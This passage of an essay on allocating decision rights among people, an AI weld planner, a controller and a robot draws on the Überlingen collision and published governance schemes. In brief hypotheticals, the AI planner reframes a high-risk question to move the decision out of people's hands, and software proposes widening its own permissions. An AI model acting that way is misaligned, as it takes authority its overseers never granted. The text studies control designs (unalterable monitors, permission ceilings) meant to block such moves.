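| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction, but the controller does not take this in |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet.

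Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision:

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed** | The aircraft move apart | The Tupolev passes above |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed** | Collision | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The problem had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other over Japan after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvre.

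In late 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the traffic conflict is over.

Under the rule, the controller normally decides each aircraft's altitude, but that authority lapses while TCAS is giving an instruction. TCAS is technically preferable because it coordinates both aircraft and reacts faster than a controller watching radar. The crews also needed to know in advance which source they would both follow. Over Überlingen, the controller and TCAS both gave orders about the same aircraft's altitude, whereas at the Hyatt nobody designed the connection because each side thought the other had.

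A written order of precedence is less useful if people do not know when it applies. TCAS did not alert the controller in Zurich, who was busy at a second workstation when the Boeing's crew reported their descent. The transition demand in the British Act addresses a similar problem by clearly signalling to the person that their role is about to change.

On the night of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the controller was doing two people's work because his colleague was resting, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance staff had switched off a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Without those lines, controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. The controller gave his instruction late, but other people had the authority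 to staff the second workstation.

### Separation of duties

Role-based access control, a method from computer security, is a precise way to keep roles apart. A permission belongs to a role, and a person has it only while they hold that role. If the welding engineer moves to another department, the firm removes them from the role and they lose all its permissions at once, so nobody has to remember which systems they could use.

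Separation of duties adds that some roles conflict. In the strict version, nobody may hold both roles at all. In the looser version, a person may hold both but may not use them on the same item:

author of the item ≠ approver of the item

The looser version suits small firms. Two engineers can each plan and approve welds, as long as neither approves their own.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) sets out who can approve the documents that an organisation lets its AI agents use. The organisation appoints stewards as viewers, editors or reviewers. Only reviewers can approve a document, and they cannot approve a version they wrote. Each appointment covers a single document, a folder, a subject tag or the whole collection, and the most specific appointment takes priority. The software enforces the ban on self-approval when a document's status changes. Hiding the "approve"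 button from the author would be weaker, because a modified program could still send the command.

The separation rule still depends on how the software identifies people, typically by email address, so someone with two accounts might be able to approve their own work. The rule is also switched on by changing one line of the configuration. If the same line can switch it off, anyone allowed to edit it has more power than any reviewer. The right to appoint people and change these settings therefore needs its own role, and a second person should confirm each change.

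AI drafting creates a further loophole. If an engineer tells the AI planner to produce a plan for welding at 92 °C and then approves the result, the software may record the planner as the author and the engineer as the approver. The names differ, so the check passes, but the engineer has approved their own idea. A firm should record who instructed the AI as well as which AI wrote the plan. An engineer who only sets the limits can still judge whether the plan meets them, and the rules on responsible charge call for that involvement. If the engineer dictated the plan's content, someone else should approve it.

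### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad plans. If they work independently, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time. When copying, they add nothing and the pair misses 10%. Otherwise the pair misses 1%. Overall, the pair misses

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

For the planner that produces 8 bad plans a week, or 400 in a 50-week year, the difference is large:

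| How often the second reviewer copies | Share of bad plans both miss | Bad plans that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 4 |
| One time in ten | 1.9% | 7.6 |
| Half the time | 5.5% | 22 |
| Always | 10% | 40 |

Adding reviewers is a poor remedy for missed errors when they often copy earlier reviewers' decisions. Each further reviewer who copies half the time removes only 45% of the remaining errors, so it takes five such reviewers to do as well as two independent ones.

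Even the 1% is optimistic, because people who never speak to each other still find the same cases difficult. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Organisational separation does not guarantee independence either. A long-standing engineering standard requires independent checkers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots if they use the same AI model. Two reviewers who both start from the same AI summary of a weld plan have a similar problem. Each should record a verdict before seeing the other's, just as they should before seeing an AI's answer, and at least one should work from the original records.

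The calculation applies only when both people look for the same errors. If the welding engineer checks the steel and the safety reviewer checks the guards, the plan has two signatures, but only one person has checked each subject, so a welding error still gets through 10% of the time.

### Small teams, delays and absences

A workshop with three employees cannot fill a dozen separate roles, but it can combine roles that do not check each other, such as scheduling and dealing with the vessel's owner, and keep apart those that do. Sulpovar and colleagues let a single author switch off the separation rule, which is reasonable for personal notes but not for a pressure vessel. An engineer who works alone can pay an outside reviewer to check the few most important decisions, such as a waiver or a new envelope.

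Adding roles need not cause long delays. Four people who each take two hours delay a job by eight hours if they work one after another, but by only two if they work at the same time. They can do this when their questions do not depend on each other's answers. Most jobs also need only some of the roles. For example, a change to the welding current does not usually need the owner's representative.

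Absence is a more serious problem. If each of four role-holders is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are available only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each has a deputy who is also independently available 90% of the time, each role is covered 99% of the time, and all four are covered 96% of the time.

Deputies have to meet the same competence and independence requirements as the people they replace. If the role goes to whoever is free, the plan's author could end up approving their own plan. A general fallback, such as Sulpovar and colleagues' collection-wide steward, ensures that somebody can decide, but not that they know the subject.

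If no suitable person is available, the work should wait, provided it is in a safe state. If waiting is dangerous, the firm needs to have named someone in advance to make the decision, as the American reactor rules do for emergencies.

### Too many people to check properly

When a decision involves many roles, each person may assume that someone else has checked it. In the law firm that Mao and colleagues describe, the paralegal approves the AI's suggestions without being able to follow its reasoning, and the senior lawyer sees even less of that reasoning. The two therefore share responsibility, but it is "insufficiently claimed".

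Adding a second reviewer can make the work less safe, because each reviewer may relax knowing the other is there. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad plans. Two independent reviewers will together miss more than that if each one's miss rate rises above about 32%. If the second reviewer also copies the first half the time, the threshold falls to about 17%.

This is a reason to give each question a named holder, not to give one person every question. Signers should also state what they checked. If a signer writes "I measured 103 °C at the joint with the second thermometer" instead of the vague "Approved", the others know what they no longer need to check and what they still do. If the workshop wants a second person to measure the temperature, it should get that person's reading before showing them the first.

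## Complete allocations compared on one example

After defining its human roles, a workshop still has to combine them with the planner, the controller and the robot. Several published schemes do this. When applied to the repair at 92 °C, they all prevent the planner from welding on its own authority, but most don't specify who may restart the robot or who may waive the preheat.

### Sorting by risk

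*Human-controllable AI* has the simplest scheme, with three tiers. AI may make decisions alone in low-risk routine tasks, such as data entry. At medium risk, it may propose decisions under human supervision. At high risk, as with surgical robots, it may only support the person who decides. The scheme is based on earlier literature and argument, not on an experiment.

Under the risk tiers, a person would decide on the weld because welding a pressure vessel is high-risk. But the tiers don't distinguish the welding engineer from the site manager, since both are human. They also have no obvious place for the controller, whose block takes effect without anyone's agreement. The same work suggests giving ordinary users start and stop buttons and letting experts change the rules. In this example, the operator could then restart the robot simply because they are allowed to stop it.

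### Permission separate from capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. Assessors grade what an AI system can do from C1 to C5, and that grade caps the system's permission level, which runs from A1 to A5. They then lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the system acts only when a person calls on it, the company does not deploy it.

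The evidence is two systems in use at the company, with no measurements of how well the scheme worked. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue that goal unsupervised (C4), but the company lets it act only under supervision (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but is allowed only to advise (A2), because a sizing mistake is hard to undo once the part is down a well.

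A weld is just as hard to undo, so the planner would probably also stay at A2, however good its calculations are. The scheme's main strength is that a better planner does not automatically gain more authority. But like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the levels do not specify which person must approve, restart or waive.

### Ambiguity and risk

MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) adds a second dimension to risk. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from June 2026, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It defines ambiguity as how far the data leave the answer open:

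| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate | Consequential: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: AI generates options and people choose | Strategic: people lead and AI supports |

The decision about the weld can fall into either high-risk box, depending on the question asked. "Is the steel at 100 °C?" has a clear answer, so a machine can settle it within limits. "Will eight degrees matter for this steel?" is open to interpretation, so people should lead. A planner that replaces the first question with the second moves the decision into the other box. The briefing makes people responsible for framing high-risk decisions, which would prevent such a move if they noticed that the question had changed.

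Its definition of risk covers financial, operational and reputational loss, but not injury. Its main example is the telecommunications company One NZ, whose firmest limit was never to quote a customer the wrong price. One NZ also names a business owner for every AI agent. This would help at the workshop, but the planner's owner may not be the right person to restart a robot.

### Separating the steps

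*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) divides the steps from proposal to action among separate components. An AI proposes an action, and a rule engine decides on it using rules that people have signed. Another service then issues a single-use permit, and the target system acts only after a checkpoint verifies the permit. An action that nobody could reverse within five minutes goes to a person, as the weld would. Goujon, who works at IBM France, wrote this for large computer systems, excludes uses such as flight control, and reports no empirical results.

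Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested a similar design for an excavator against 552 simulated attacks, 504 of which could have led to an unauthorised movement. A version that checked only whether the movement was physically possible let all 504 through. A version that checked everything at approval, but only the permit's validity just before the movement, let 120 of them through. The complete design let none through and still accepted all 120 legitimate commands.

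The same weakness could arise on the weld. If the steel is at 103 °C when the engineer approves a plan but cools to 95 °C before the arc starts, the approval is genuine but out of date, so the controller has to check the temperature again at the start.

These schemes provide only partial answers on restarting and waiving:

| Scheme | Who may restart | Who may waive |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Anyone with the ordinary start button | Unclear; experts may change rules |
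| Permission separate from capability | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ambiguity and risk | Not covered | People handle exceptions, but no role is named |
| Goujon's separate steps | Not in the list of responsibilities, which does cover emergency stops | Two named people may loosen a rule; nothing separate for a single case |
| Excavator | The system, after fresh authorisation | Not covered |

### One full allocation

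The table below is an illustration, not a published standard. It assumes that the workshop chose 100 °C, above the legal minimum, and so can waive it. The outside engineer works for the same firm but is not responsible for the project's schedule or cost. The safety reviewer and the owner's representative have already approved the guards and the decision to repair. A dash means no authority.

| | AI planner | Controller | Robot | Operator | Welding engineer | Inspector | Shift supervisor | Outside engineer | Site manager |
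|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose** | Plans, rule changes | – | – | Rule changes | Limits for plans, waivers | Rule changes | Rule changes | – | Waivers |
| **Explain** | Evidence for proposals | Reading and rule applied | Movement log | Own readings | Own approvals | Own findings | Own restarts | Own decisions | Own requests |
| **Check** | Advice only | Temperature, limits, signatures | – | Joint temperature | Plan | Finished weld | Cell is empty | Waivers, rule changes | – |
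| **Approve** | – | – | – | – | Plan | – | – | – | Schedule |
| **Execute** | – | Switches the arm's power | Welds | Fits the heater | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Stop** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Restart** | – | Only after waiting for heat | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| **Waive** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, with consent | – |
| **Change the rule** | – | – | – | – | Tighten alone, loosen jointly | – | – | Tighten alone, loosen jointly | – |

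The consent in the "waive" row comes from a representative of the people who will work beside the vessel. The last row follows Goujon, who lets one person tighten a rule immediately but requires two signatures to loosen it.

Everyone can stop the work, even when the system rates the risk as low. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a mathematically verified safety policy for robots that work beside people, also permits a stop at every risk level. A refinery may need a narrower rule because an abrupt shutdown can itself be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a California regulation under which any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge orders it. The right to stop only helps people who recognise the danger. *The Law of Stop* also describes a chemical leak that killed four workers at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014 after the control room misread several alarms.

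In the restart row, the controller can start the weld once the steel is warm. This is slightly more lenient than the design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), where a person must reset the robot after every stop.

The table omits whoever administers the controller's software. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out that an administrator may be able to cause an action through an update or by disabling a check, without any formal right to approve it. As with changes to role settings, a second person should confirm each update. The workshop should also compare the table with what people do in practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* proposes using decision logs and interviews to measure the difference between the two, though its author has not yet tested the method.

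### Five events

| Event | Who acts | What the workshop records | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 92 °C | The controller blocks the arm and leaves the heater on; the operator measures the joint | Both readings, the time and the version of the rule | The arm stays blocked until the steel is warm enough, or until a restart if anyone has opened the cell |
| The network link fails during the weld | The robot finishes the current pass and holds still; the operator goes to the cell | The time, the position on the seam and the version of the plan | The heater stays on and no new pass begins, even if the link returns |
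| The site manager approves the plan | The controller rejects the signature and sends the plan to the welding engineer | The manager's name and role, the plan and the rejection | The plan goes to the engineer's deputy, then lapses at the end of the shift |
| The operator finds that the sensor sits too close to the heater | The operator stops the work; either engineer blocks all welds that rely on this sensor | The faulty rule and every weld it admitted | The block stays, and the outside engineer warns the owners of finished vessels |
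| The planner proposes 90 °C for this steel, citing 500 sound welds | The welding engineer and the outside engineer review the rule | The data, the steels covered, and both verdicts with reasons | The minimum stays at 100 °C |

Under Goujon's design, a permission may rest only on data from a component other than the AI requesting it, and the AI's own statements may only add restrictions. When the sensor reads 92 °C, the planner cannot release the arm by calculating that the joint is really at 102 °C. But if the sensor read 101 °C and the planner calculated 95 °C, that lower figure could block the weld.

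**The lost link.** The controller keeps working without the network because it is wired to the robot and its sensors. *ARC-2* (2026) distinguishes withdrawing a robot's permission from physically stopping it, because a robot that halts while lifting a patient into a wheelchair could cause the harm it was meant to avoid. It proposes asking a qualified operator to take over, then making a controlled stop if the handover takes too long. If the current weld pass ends in 90 seconds and the operator needs three minutes to reach the cell, the operator cannot take over in time. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a robot in this position needs a way to wait safely by itself. The welding engineer has to decide in advance that finishing the pass is safer than leaving it half done.

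**The wrong approver.** The manager's signature is genuine, but a valid identity does not establish authority for a particular task, as *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. If somebody discovers the wrong signature only after the weld, the vessel should stay out of use until the welding engineer has reviewed the plan and the inspector has examined the weld. The manager might instead tell the planner to lower the controller's limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends checking each action against the authority of the agent that performs it, not that of the person who requested it. The planner has no right to change the limit, so the controller rejects the change.

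**The faulty rule.** Goujon would replace the rule with an earlier sound version, issued under a new number, and cancel every permit granted under the faulty one. These steps protect only future welds. Wang and colleagues add that having accepted a result earlier does not show that it is still valid after a change. If the fault lasted three weeks at 400 welds a week, the inspector has up to 1,200 welds to re-examine. The inspector can find them only if the workshop recorded which version of the rule admitted each weld.

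**The proposal to lower the preheat.** This proposal concerns future welds, so the current weld still waits for 100 °C. By the same calculation as for a statistical gate, 500 welds without a crack show with 95% confidence only that the crack rate is below about 0.6%. Up to 2.4 welds a week could still crack. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 welds without a crack, or 75 weeks of production. Tests on deliberately difficult joints could provide strong evidence sooner. The two engineers also have to judge what the evidence means, because even complete evidence can justify a refusal. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, all the required evidence was present and the design failed.

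### Whether the table is too slow

The table's nine rows and nine columns should not cause much delay. Routine welds within an approved envelope need no individual signature, so most of the table matters only when something goes wrong. MIT CISR reports that One NZ similarly chose to automate many customer requests because having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving results. If 5% of the 400 weekly plans each cause an exception that takes half an hour of staff time, exceptions will take ten hours a week.

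Dividing decision rights does not always slow the work. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared two ways for AI to search for better computer programs. In one, the agent that wrote the programs also directed the search. In the other, a separate component directed it. On a signal-processing task, the separate arrangement scored 0.760 and the combined one 0.639. On a geometry puzzle, the scores were nearly the same, but the agent that did both jobs processed 19–28% more text. The researchers ran each version only three times per task, and nobody waited for a human signature, so the result is little help in estimating how long a workshop's approvals would take.

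The cost of the people is a stronger objection. In Goujon's cost model for a computer system with 500 components, human governance accounts for 60% of the annual cost of about €450,000. The system still saves about €1.25 million a year under the central assumptions, but under pessimistic ones it costs more than it saves. On these figures, all of which are assumptions, a small workshop would probably do better to start with the rows where an error could kill someone than to hire a person for every column.

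### Widening permissions on evidence

The table could also preserve an outdated view of what AI can do. Zheng and colleagues separate a system's permissions from its abilities, which helps because a firm can raise or lower a permission without grading the abilities again. This separation does not establish how much evidence a firm needs before raising a permission.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a system may earn more authority through good performance only below a ceiling that no performance can move. The permission in force is whatever lies within both the proposed permission and the ceiling:

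permission in force = proposed permission ∩ ceiling

Suppose the ceiling covers steel 10 to 20 mm thick, preheated to at least 100 °C. At first, the planner's plans may run without individual approval only for steel up to 12 mm thick. After good results, the software proposes extending this permission to steel up to 25 mm thick and lowering the minimum preheat to 95 °C. The formula allows an extension only up to 20 mm and keeps the minimum at 100 °C, and only people can issue a new ceiling.

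Zhang and Zhang prove that a changing AI system cannot exceed the ceiling, as long as every action passes through a monitor that the AI cannot alter and the monitor correctly judges what each action could do. The proof would not cover a command that appears to change only the welding speed but also reduces the heat reaching the joint.

Permission for an AI system to take an action has to rest on evidence about that kind of action. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), skill at analysis is not evidence that a system can act alone, and results from a test environment count elsewhere only under defined conditions. A planner that calculates cooling rates well has therefore not shown that it can safely start a robot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of action. It also discusses a practitioner's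 proposal to widen an AI's authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but finds no measurement behind that figure. Reviewers who aren't paying attention could easily produce the same approval rate.

For the weld, the workshop could first run the planner on old jobs with known results, then run it alongside the engineers for several months without using its plans. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes similar stages for AI that maps disasters from satellite images, but reports that no system has formally passed even the first. That stage requires consistency over repeated attempts and declining to answer when appropriate, and no existing benchmark measures both. Even under a rule that allows promotion on evidence, permissions will stay fixed if nobody pays for the tests.

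Reducing a permission should be easier than widening it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an AI agent needs both evidence and a recorded human authorisation to gain autonomy in a skill, but loses it automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents, for example when a new version of the model performs worse. Waiting for worse results is too slow for welds that may crack after two years. Zhang and Zhang's approach suits such welds better because it suspends a permission as soon as the system changes in a way the original grant did not allow for. A new planner model would then return to individual approval before it made any bad welds.

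Evidence could eventually change the restart row too. If tests showed that the controller's sensors reliably detect anyone in the cell, the workshop could let it restart after more kinds of stop. A record of good welds would not justify changing the waiver row, because it does not show that the people beside the vessel have agreed to a greater risk.
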